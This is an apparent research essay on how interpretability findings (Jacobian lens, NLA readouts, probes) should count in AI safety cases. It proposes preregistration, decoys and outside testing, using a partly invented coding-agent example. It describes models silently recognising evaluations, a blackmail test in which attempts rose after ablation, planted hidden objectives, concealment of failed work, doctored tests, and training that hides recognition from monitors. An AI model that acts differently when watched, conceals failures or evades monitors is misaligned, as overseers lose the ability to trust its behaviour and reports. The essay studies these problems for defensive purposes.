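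An interpretability tool can be good at showing that a model is representing something and still poor at showing that it isn't. A clear example is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. They measure how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the final layer's activation at that token and every later one. Averaging over tokens and a thousand prompts gives a matrix,

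$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's last step then converts this estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the researchers read the highest-scoring tokens. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, these tokens reflect what the activation tends to make the model say in general, not its effect in one prompt.

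The lens can reveal things a transcript does not. In the test that gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for about thirty such words. The model had attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the removal, and attempted it in 13 afterwards. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, although it still refused in most runs.

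Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, questions this experiment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. He points out that removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write that it is in a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects recognising the test to have some effect.

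Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model with the hidden reward-model objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top words even when the question was 17 times 23, and never appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. This comparison is good evidence that the finding is not a false alarm. But Nanda points out that planting a fault can make a model represent the subject constantly, so a fault that arose naturally might not show up as clearly.

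An empty readout is much weaker evidence. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so a plan without such a name might not appear. The lens also misses a great deal of the model's processing. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, but kept writing in Spanish when allowed to continue it, so its continuation evidently relied on something outside the part they had changed. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way, and they decline to claim that monitoring with it is sufficient.

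They also report a probable miss. An automated investigator used the lens to examine the transcript of Opus 4.6's Russian reply to the vodka message. Asked whether the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka", the investigator answered no, because it found no words specific to Russian that early. The NLA, the SAE and the champagne edit had all suggested that the model did. The investigator read only one layer and the top 25 words, so a broader reading might have found more. It mistakenly treated the absence of such words as evidence that the model was not representing anything Russian.

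Tom McGrath, chief scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire, told a journalist that the lens shows new things but may miss others that are there. He thought auditors would probably want more of a guarantee.

Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, and his review of the lens fits that view. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives. He adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar" of reliability.

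The best reply is that a safety case doesn't need any one tool to be reliable. Nanda himself values unreliable techniques because researchers can use them to check each other, and he sees tools like the lens as a backup to reading a model's written reasoning. Several mediocre searches can together provide real reassurance if they miss different things, but this is hard to show. In audits of Opus 4.6, a position that the NLA had flagged got a higher lens score than one it hadn't about 85% of the time. Nanda suspects that the two tools agree partly because both rely on how the model represents words, so they could also miss the same things.

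### When a worrying finding is enough to act on

A worrying finding can justify action even if it is probably wrong. Let $K$ be the cost of acting and $H$ the harm that acting would avert if the problem is real. On average, acting is worthwhile when $P\times H$ exceeds $K$, or

$$P(\text{problem}\mid\text{finding})>\frac{K}{H}.$$

Suppose a coding agent that conceals failed work would cost its users $10 million (all figures here are invented). Running fifty more tasks and reading the transcripts costs $1,000 and would expose the problem in time to fix it, so this check is worthwhile if the probability of a problem is above 0.01%. Delaying the release to retrain the agent costs $1 million, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10%.

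The investigator's search of 20,000 features left the probability of a problem at about 1%, high enough to justify the check but not the delay. A clean comparison with 100 harmless transcripts would have raised it to about 17%, enough to justify the delay.

In the first case, though, the probability was already 1% before anyone looked, so the check was worth running even without the feature. The feature only helps in choosing which tasks to try first.

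A reviewer who uses a finding as a defeater therefore only has to argue that the probability is high enough to justify a specific response, such as another test. The developer can answer by running the test or by showing that the probability is lower.

It takes less evidence to cast doubt on a test than to show that a model is dangerous. Without the steering and lens results, a developer might present the absence of blackmail attempts in 180 tests as strong evidence of the model's good character. The words "fake" and "fictional" in the readout give reason to doubt that inference, even if the model has no bad goals. The readout alone would be reasonable grounds for a reviewer to ask for more realistic tests, before anyone had removed any directions from the model.

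### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid considering the consequences of such mistakes, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and they have to decide when it is strong enough. We would demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

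Heather Douglas has argued that scientists face inductive risk long before they reach a conclusion, for instance when they decide how to classify an ambiguous observation. On her view, they can't avoid that risk entirely by reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others. A developer could publish a search's sensitivity and false-alarm rate and let a regulator choose the threshold, but interpretability also involves earlier choices of this kind. Anthropic's rule of counting a transcript as aware after one positive reading in 50 is cautious for someone deciding whether to trust a test, but its false alarms make it a poor choice for someone trying to prove that a model recognises tests.

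Douglas also argues that consequences can affect how much evidence a scientist should demand, but are not themselves evidence. If a delay would be expensive, that is a reason to require a higher probability that the agent is dishonest before delaying, but it isn't a reason to think the agent is honest.

The same threshold applies to reassurance. If a delay costs $1 million and the possible harm is $1 billion, the developer should delay unless the probability of a problem is below 0.1%. A search with a 5% false-alarm rate would need a sensitivity of about 99.1% for an empty result alone to lower that probability from 10% to 0.1%. To demonstrate this sensitivity at 95% confidence, investigators would have to find roughly 350 independent planted faults without missing any. No published test of an interpretability tool comes close, so an empty search can only supplement other evidence when the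 possible harm is this large.

Barrett and colleagues make the same point about safety cases in general, which need more confidence as the possible harm grows. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work is appropriate for each level of risk. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer must decide how much is enough.

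### Objections to the asymmetry

If weak evidence is enough to justify a check, a company could spend all its time on checks. In the search of 20,000 features, each of the 20 or so that look incriminating has about a 0.03% chance of marking a real problem. If the problem would cause $10 million in harm, checking one feature is worth up to $3,000. But all the checks together are worth at most $100,000, because the original probability of the harm was 1%. That pays for 100 checks at $1,000 each, and a team that examines many transcripts, layers and tools could easily produce thousands of leads.

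False alarms can also make investigators miss real problems. In AuditBench, one tool steered the models towards honesty, but the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents auditing them investigated these false admissions. Agents with this tool succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 35.5% for agents that had only ordinary conversation. Adding a noisy tool can therefore waste time and make it less reassuring when a search finds nothing.

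This is a good argument for ranking leads, but not for ignoring them. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by how much they would lower confidence in the main claim, whether they would break its logic, how likely they are to hold up, and how much work they would take to resolve. A reviewer could rank a lead about concealment above one about flattery even if the features behind them fired equally strongly.

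A more serious worry is that developers will apply the asymmetry backwards, dismissing worrying leads as "merely exploratory" while citing empty searches as reassurance. Probability theory limits how far they can do this consistently. Averaged over the possible results, the probability of a problem after the search must equal the probability before it:

$$p=P(\text{finding})\,P(\text{problem}\mid\text{finding})+P(\text{nothing})\,P(\text{problem}\mid\text{nothing}).$$

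Suppose a developer thinks that a search has a 10% chance of producing a worrying finding, and that such a finding would raise the probability of a problem only from 10% to 12%. Finding nothing can then lower that probability only to 9.8%. A developer who would have given little weight to a worrying finding from such a search therefore can't take much reassurance from finding nothing.

Treating findings as weak evidence and an empty search as strong evidence is consistent only if the search raises alarms very often. If a search has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, a finding raises a 10% risk only to 17%, while an empty search lowers it to 1.1%. But investigators would then find something worrying in more than half of all models. A developer who describes a search this way should be able to show many false alarms from earlier models and evidence that the search catches nearly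 all planted faults.

For most current tools, it is easier to defend the reverse policy of taking worrying findings seriously and treating an empty result as almost uninformative. Suppose a search reports a problem in only 1% of models, and 90% of those reports are correct. If the risk of a problem was 10% before the search, an empty result lowers it only to 9.2%. These error rates justify treating the two results differently, so doing so isn't biased against the developer.

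The asymmetry may also lead developers under commercial pressure not to search at all, if any worrying lead can hold up a release and an empty search earns little credit. Reviewers can weaken this incentive by asking only for a quick check when a lead first appears, and holding up a release only if the lead survives that check. They can also give developers credit for measuring how sensitive their search is, even if the sensitivity turns out to be low.

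## What rules would keep discovery and confirmation apart in a safety case?

A reviewer can give a developer credit for a careful search only if the safety case shows what the investigators searched, what they predicted and what they tested afterwards. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases don't specify how independent, complete, recent or reproducible their evidence is. They sort evidence into seven families: tests of behaviour, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and "mechanistic" evidence, which includes interpretability. About 40 of the studies explicitly use behavioural tests, and six use mechanistic evidence.

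This taxonomy classifies evidence by the method that produced it, so an NLA reading found by chance would get the same label as one that passed a test fixed in advance. The following proposed rules would distinguish the two.

1. Label every finding by how the investigators reached it.
2. Record what they searched, including what they dropped.
3. Write down the claim, and what would refute it, before testing it.
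4. Test it on prompts, and where possible model checkpoints, that the search did not use.
5. Report the tool's error rates for that kind of claim.
6. Have someone else run the decisive test.
7. Say what the safety case would lose if the developer withdrew the finding.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent wants to claim that "the model does not privately recognise our tests". The agent reported its failures honestly on all 500 tasks in the miniature safety case, but this is weak evidence about its ordinary work if it knew that someone was checking. The developer also can't infer from the agent's silence that it didn't know. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5.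 Yet it mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

All the numbers in the coding agent's records below are invented.

### Labels and search records

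In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) studied whether language models work out intermediate values before writing an answer. An appendix gives the status of every analysis, using four main labels.

| Label | What the researcher had fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Preregistered | Thresholds and verdicts, frozen in a dated commit before the run |
| Rule before running | How to read the result of a follow-up analysis, written before seeing that result |
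| Exploratory | A decision rule in the code, but no frozen plan |
| Pilot | No decision rule; the run helped to choose a later design |

Some rows have even more candid labels, such as "post hoc, no rule" or a note that the rule was written "after the estimates were known". Shalev Merin's use of "exploratory" is stricter than usual, because the code already contained a decision rule. Three plainer labels could be enough for a safety case: *found by searching*, *checked against a rule written first*, and *tested under a frozen plan*.

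Labelling takes almost no effort, apart from some arguments over borderline cases, but readers may mistake the highest label for a verdict on the finding. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which calls on the field to develop shared auditing guidelines, warns that a study can pass a checklist and give a false sense of rigour. Publishing the outcome next to the label helps. In Shalev Merin's table, many of the preregistered analyses came out as "unclear" or "unscorable".

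The second rule takes more work to follow. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for behavioural experiments on language models. Researchers would report the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and the history of their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested whether mentioning a number shifts a model's later estimates towards it, as it does with people. Combining nine models with several ways of presenting the number and a few other design choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed a stronger effect than is usually found in humans, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have published any of these results with a method that looked sensible.

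For interpretability, the record would also have to cover layers, tokens, features and tools. The coding agent's investigators might write:

> *Exploratory note, 3 March (found by searching).* Two investigators spent eight days on 60 of the 500 honesty tasks and 60 ordinary coding tasks. They read a release candidate's activations with an NLA, at three layers and with four ways of choosing tokens. At layer 40, in the first 20 tokens of the agent's final report, the NLA's output mentioned an evaluation of the agent in two honesty tasks and one ordinary task. Other combinations of layer and tokens produced such mentions in one to seven honesty tasks. The investigators dropped a probe because it fired on anything laid out like an exam question. They also dropped an SAE feature labelled "being examined", which fired on 19 honesty tasks and four ordinary ones. They thought it was responding to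 the names of test files but did not check. The resulting lead is that the agent may rarely recognise these tasks as tests of its behaviour.

Without the dropped items, a reviewer would see only a reassuring interpretation. The SAE feature is some evidence against that interpretation, and the investigators' reason for ignoring the feature is a guess. A reviewer who knows this can ask for the next test to include ordinary tasks with similar file names.

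Researchers may explore less freely if they have to record every dead end. Vaccaro answers a similar worry by noting that the template allows exploration and only requires researchers to label it. Some may still fear that a hostile reader will quote the one awkward feature out of context. A reasonable compromise is to put counts and dropped findings in the safety case and show the full log only to the reviewer.

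### A claim that can fail

The claim "The model does not privately recognise our tests" is too vague to test. It leaves open which tests are covered, how many the model could recognise before the claim became false, and what counts as recognition. Recognition is hard to define for an agent that routinely works with software tests. *Value Leakage* (2026) handles a similar problem with a rubric that scores written signs of evaluation awareness from 1 to 7 and lists cases that don't count. For instance, using the word "test" isn't always enough.

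The developer must also decide whether the claim is about the model's ability to recognize tests or about how that recognition affects its behavior. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, how well a model recognizes tests doesn't determine whether it behaves differently in them. The frozen version of the claim, given below, is only about recognition.

> The prediction, frozen on 10 March, is that the release version of the agent recognises at most 10% of the honesty tasks as tests of its behaviour. A task counts as recognised if the layer-40 NLA text for the first 20 tokens of the final report states or implies that someone is examining the agent, or if the agent writes this itself anywhere in the transcript. A mention of software tests does not count. A named version of a grading model applies this definition. The sample is 400 honesty tasks whose activations nobody has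 read. The test leaves out the remaining 40 because they are near-copies of tasks from the search. A recognition rate above 10% refutes the prediction, even if the agent reports honestly on every task.

Setting a threshold in advance takes hard thinking, and the investigators may still choose badly. Holding to it can also seem petty. Li and Sreedhar recorded one of their predictions as failed because it missed its threshold by 0.008. But readers who can see the margin can decide how much it matters. They can't easily correct for a threshold that was moved afterwards, even if they learn about the change.

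Investigators need a way to replace a bad measure. When one test failed to detect a value that the model was certainly computing, Shalev Merin designed another version, froze it, and judged it only on unseen cases. The new version also had to give no false alarms on 420 artificial data sets that contained no such value. It gave none, though it later gave one in another 270. Vaccaro's template also allows foreseeable changes if researchers write down the conditions first. For example, they might specify that they will switch to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

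The fourth rule requires fresh material, but testing on fresh prompts of the same kind can repeat the same mistake. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and ordinary chats as examples of real use. The probe separated the two almost perfectly. Devbunova then rewrote ordinary users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe classed 94.5% of them as evaluation. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout. A second probe, trained on both layouts in both contexts, made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. Its true error rate may be higher, because its training and test examples came from the same data sets, which it could have learned to recognise.

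The coding agent's test therefore needs decoys, meaning ordinary tasks that look like honesty tasks. These take time to build, and the developer can't use them for anything else beforehand. Testing the release version instead of the candidate used in the search takes little work by comparison, but the two will share most of their training. A developer who writes both the tests and the decoys may well overlook the same cues in each, which is a reason to let the reviewer write some of the decoys.

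### Error rates for this kind of claim

Outside observers usually can't tell whether a model silently recognised a particular prompt as a test, so error rates for claims that it did are hard to measure. To get a label for each answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to add the symbol § whenever it believed someone was evaluating it, without mentioning the symbol or the belief in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict when the symbol would appear, using ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. All of these methods were built on the original model, so they had no information about the symbol's meaning. None consistently beat chance.

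*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) seems to report the opposite, because in every model it tested, a probe could distinguish evaluation prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But that score measures whether a probe can tell which data set a prompt came from. The model itself may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request, or suspect a real user of testing it, so a developer could not use the 0.7 as an error rate for the coding agent's claim.

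Donnelly and colleagues' result is also limited, since they did not test NLAs and their model hardly ever used the symbol on tasks where it acted as an agent. Even when its instructions said the interaction was an evaluation, the symbol appeared in at most 6.3% of its answers on the two agentic benchmarks. The result is therefore a reason to demand error rates for the coding agent's NLA, but it doesn't supply them.

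Suppose the developer finds 200 tasks in other test suites where the agent eventually wrote that someone was testing it. Applied before the agent wrote this, the NLA flags 160 of them, a sensitivity of 80%, though the true rate could be as low as 74%. On 300 ordinary tasks, half of them decoys, the NLA flags six, a false-alarm rate of 2%, though the true rate could be as high as 4.3%.

Let $q$ be the share of honesty tasks that the NLA flags, $r$ the share that the agent really recognises, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Then

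$$q=rs+(1-r)f.$$

False alarms can only add flags, so $r$ is at most $q/s$. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so $r$ is at least $(q-f)/(1-f)$. The developer can use the cautious end of each estimate to write a decision rule as simple counts, then freeze it.

| Honesty tasks flagged, out of 400 | Verdict | What the limits imply, with about 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | Pass | The agent recognises fewer than 10% |
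| 19 to 74 | Unclear | The rate could be on either side of 10% |
| 75 or more | Fail | The agent recognises more than 10% |

A fourth verdict, unscorable, applies if the NLA flags fewer than 30 of 50 new tasks in which the agent later writes that it is being tested.

This rule takes more work than the others, because the developer has to measure error rates again for each kind of claim and probably for each major version of the model. It can also give a false impression of precision. An agent that does not write down its recognition may represent it differently from one that is about to, in which case 80% is the wrong sensitivity. The developer could check this by training a copy of the agent, as Donnelly and colleagues did. If no suitable controls exist, the finding should still be treated as a lead.

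### An outside tester

A developer who has spent months on a model will find it hard to judge ambiguous readings neutrally. Under the sixth rule, an outside reviewer would hold the unread tasks, choose the date, run the NLA and count the flags. The reviewer would need access to activations, which for a closed model means working on the developer's systems, and both sides may lack the time.

Outside testers may also be worse at using the tool. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third study found both partly right, but their methods made a direct comparison impossible. If a reviewer and a developer disagree, the reviewer isn't automatically correct. A frozen plan reduces this problem because it leaves the reviewer few choices, and the repeated controls show whether the tool works when the reviewer uses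 it. For claims that matter less, a separate team inside the company could run the test, provided the safety case discloses this.

### What depends on the finding

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person who approves a deployment should keep a register of what they don't understand. For each item, they record how well they understand it (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether their decision depends on understanding it. If it doesn't, they can leave the gap. Otherwise they must fill it, justify trusting someone else's understanding, or decline to decide.

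The method's first trial involved an imaginary robotics company that wanted a coding agent to write code for its products. The team member who filled in the register for the safety argument understood only the role of "claimed performance of the oversight controls", and the decision did depend on it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues designed tests of understanding. In one, an expert changes a fact, such as how well the controls perform, and the decision-maker predicts the consequences and records the prediction before seeing the answer. The researchers have not yet run these tests, so nobody knows how well they work.

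For the coding agent, the register might include these rows.

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the NLA turns an activation into text | Role only | No, only on its error rates | Record the gap |
| Why the feature "being examined" fired on 19 tasks | Not at all | Yes | Run the feature on decoys with similar file names |
| Whether silent recognition looks like recognition the agent writes down | Partially | Yes | Test a specially trained copy, or state the assumption in the safety case |

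The developer can also calculate how much the finding contributes to the safety case. If the agent conceals nothing in $n$ tasks, its true rate of concealment on such tasks is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For all 500 tasks, that limit is 0.6%. If the agent recognised 10% of them as tests, and was honest on those only because it recognised them, 450 informative tasks remain and the limit rises to 0.7%. But without the finding, the developer can't rule out that the agent recognised all 500, and the suite shows only that the agent is honest when it may think someone is checking.

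A company could avoid having to confirm its interpretability findings by calling them all "supplementary", and readers would still find them reassuring. The seventh rule makes this harder. If the safety case would lose nothing without a finding, the finding belongs in an appendix, and the conclusion should be stated with the same confidence if the appendix is removed.

### A pass and a failure

Suppose the reviewer runs the test and the NLA flags 12 of the 400 tasks. The true flag rate could be as high as 5.2%, and dividing by the lowest plausible sensitivity, 74%, gives about 7%. The safety case could then include this entry:

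> *This claim was tested under a frozen plan and passed.* An outside reviewer found signs in 12 of 400 honesty tasks that the agent recognised it was being tested. Allowing for the NLA's measured misses, the release version recognised at most about 7% of these tasks as tests of its behaviour. This estimate assumes that the NLA detects recognition equally often whether or not the agent later writes it down. The result does not cover other test suites or later versions. Without this result, the honesty suite would not show how the agent behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

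The original sentence, "the model does not privately recognise our tests", doesn't appear. The developer never tested anything so broad.

If the NLA flags 88 tasks instead, the best estimate of the recognition rate is $(0.22-0.02)/(0.80-0.02)$, or about 26%, with cautious limits of 14% and 36%.

> *The prediction failed a test under a frozen plan.* The developer predicted that the agent would recognise at most 10% of the honesty tasks. An outside reviewer found signs of recognition in 88 of 400, which implies a rate of at least 14%. The safety case no longer uses the honesty suite as evidence about unobserved work. Until a new suite passes the same test, the agent may change code only where a person reviews every change.

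The developer will probably want to defend the suite by arguing that, even at the upper limit of 36%, the agent failed to recognise 320 of the 500 tasks and was honest on those too, so its rate of concealment when unaware should be below 1%. This is a decent argument, but it assumes that the recognised tasks were no more tempting than the rest. The agent might have recognised precisely the tasks where concealment would have been easiest. Nobody stated this assumption before the result, so the argument should be labelled *found by searching* until someone tests it. The pass relies on the same assumption, though for far fewer tasks.

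A failure also doesn't show that the agent is dishonest. It may recognise a quarter of the tests and behave the same way regardless.

### Deadlines, secrecy and automated searches

Interpretability teams often work close to a release, when a week's delay is expensive. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that such pressure already reduces scrutiny. Running 400 tasks is quick, but agreeing on a claim, building decoys and finding a reviewer take longer. Developers can do most of this early. Feakins and colleagues point out that in other industries a safety case runs from a system's design to its retirement, so the plan could exist before the release version does. If the deadline still comes first, the company should release without counting the finding in its favour. In safety engineering, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept any remaining risk, and that person could sign off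 on releasing without the test.

Developers have good reasons to keep some plans secret. A published test may end up in training data, and a description of a weakness may help attackers. Instead of publishing a plan, developers can give it to a reviewer and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone with the file can recompute and that changes if the file is altered. The hash shows that the plan existed when the hash was published. A developer could still publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the plan that succeeded, so the reviewer also needs a numbered list of every hashed plan.

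Vaccaro argues that the low cost of experiments makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions without anyone noticing. The argument is a reply to economists, quoted by Vaccaro, who doubt the benefit of preregistration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". It seems right for AI agents, which can search at little expense, and the remedy for automated searches is fairly simple. The developer can run the agents only on systems that log every query, and keep the unread tasks where the agents can't open them. If an agent searched without a log, a reviewer should assume that it searched everything, and treat whatever it found as a lead.

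A language model could also write a convincing search history and a sensible-looking plan in minutes, even for work that nobody did. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest asking the responsible person to defend the safety case without automated help. A reviewer could ask for the same defense of a frozen claim, and compare the written search history with the raw logs.

Some claims can't be made precise. If a developer claims that a model "has good values", nobody may be able to name a reading that would count against it. The developer can test a narrower part of the claim, but the untested part shouldn't count as support for the safety case, however many reassuring readings the investigators have collected.

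### Training against a reading

A reading can lose its value if the developer uses it to change the model. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately trained a Qwen model to recognise tests without writing about them. On MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, the original model's reasoning mentioned that it was answering a test question in 34.5% of cases. Training reduced this to 17.0%, but the § symbol appeared in 99.7% of the trained model's answers. A developer who penalised a model whenever an NLA reading mentioned evaluation could do something similar by accident. Fewer readings would mention evaluation, but the model might recognise just as many tests.

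The search record should therefore list every use of a reading in training, including filtering data and choosing between checkpoints. After any such use, the developer would have to remeasure the tool's sensitivity on the new model. Even that might not be enough, because training could hide recognition that the agent doesn't write down while leaving written recognition easy to read. It is safer to keep one method out of training and use it only for the final test, much as METR recommended for Anthropic's alignment assessments. The drawback is that the reserved method may be the one that would have improved the model most.

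### Where lighter rules are enough

Applying all seven rules to every finding would create too much paperwork for investigators. Feakins and colleagues describe how safety cases can decline into "paper safety", in which people fill in documents to approve a decision they have already made. Lan and colleagues advise keeping guidelines minimal and not trusting an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice, and their advice applies to these rules too.

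A finding that just helps a team decide what to study next needs only a label marking it as exploratory and a brief note describing the search that produced it. The same is true of a worrying finding that a reviewer raises as a reason for doubt. If the reviewer had to freeze a test plan and find an outside tester first, the developer could ignore the warning in the meantime.

If a feature leads investigators to a transcript in which the agent plainly doctors a test, they can cite the transcript without measuring the feature's error rate. To rely on a monitor that uses activations to detect doctored tests, they need to measure its error rates on fresh tasks, but they don't need to agree on what the activations mean.

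Small updates to a model are harder to handle. Lee and colleagues want every safety case to name the changes that require new evidence. For the coding agent, these might include further training, new tools or a new kind of user. After such a change, if the NLA still passes its controls, the reviewer could rerun the frozen test on new tasks with the same decision rule, without repeating the search.

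The full set of rules is for reassuring claims that the safety case depends on. Suppose the honesty suite is the main reason to let the agent work unsupervised, and the suite is good evidence only if the agent seldom recognises it. Then spending a few weeks testing whether the agent seldom recognises it is a normal part of using the suite.
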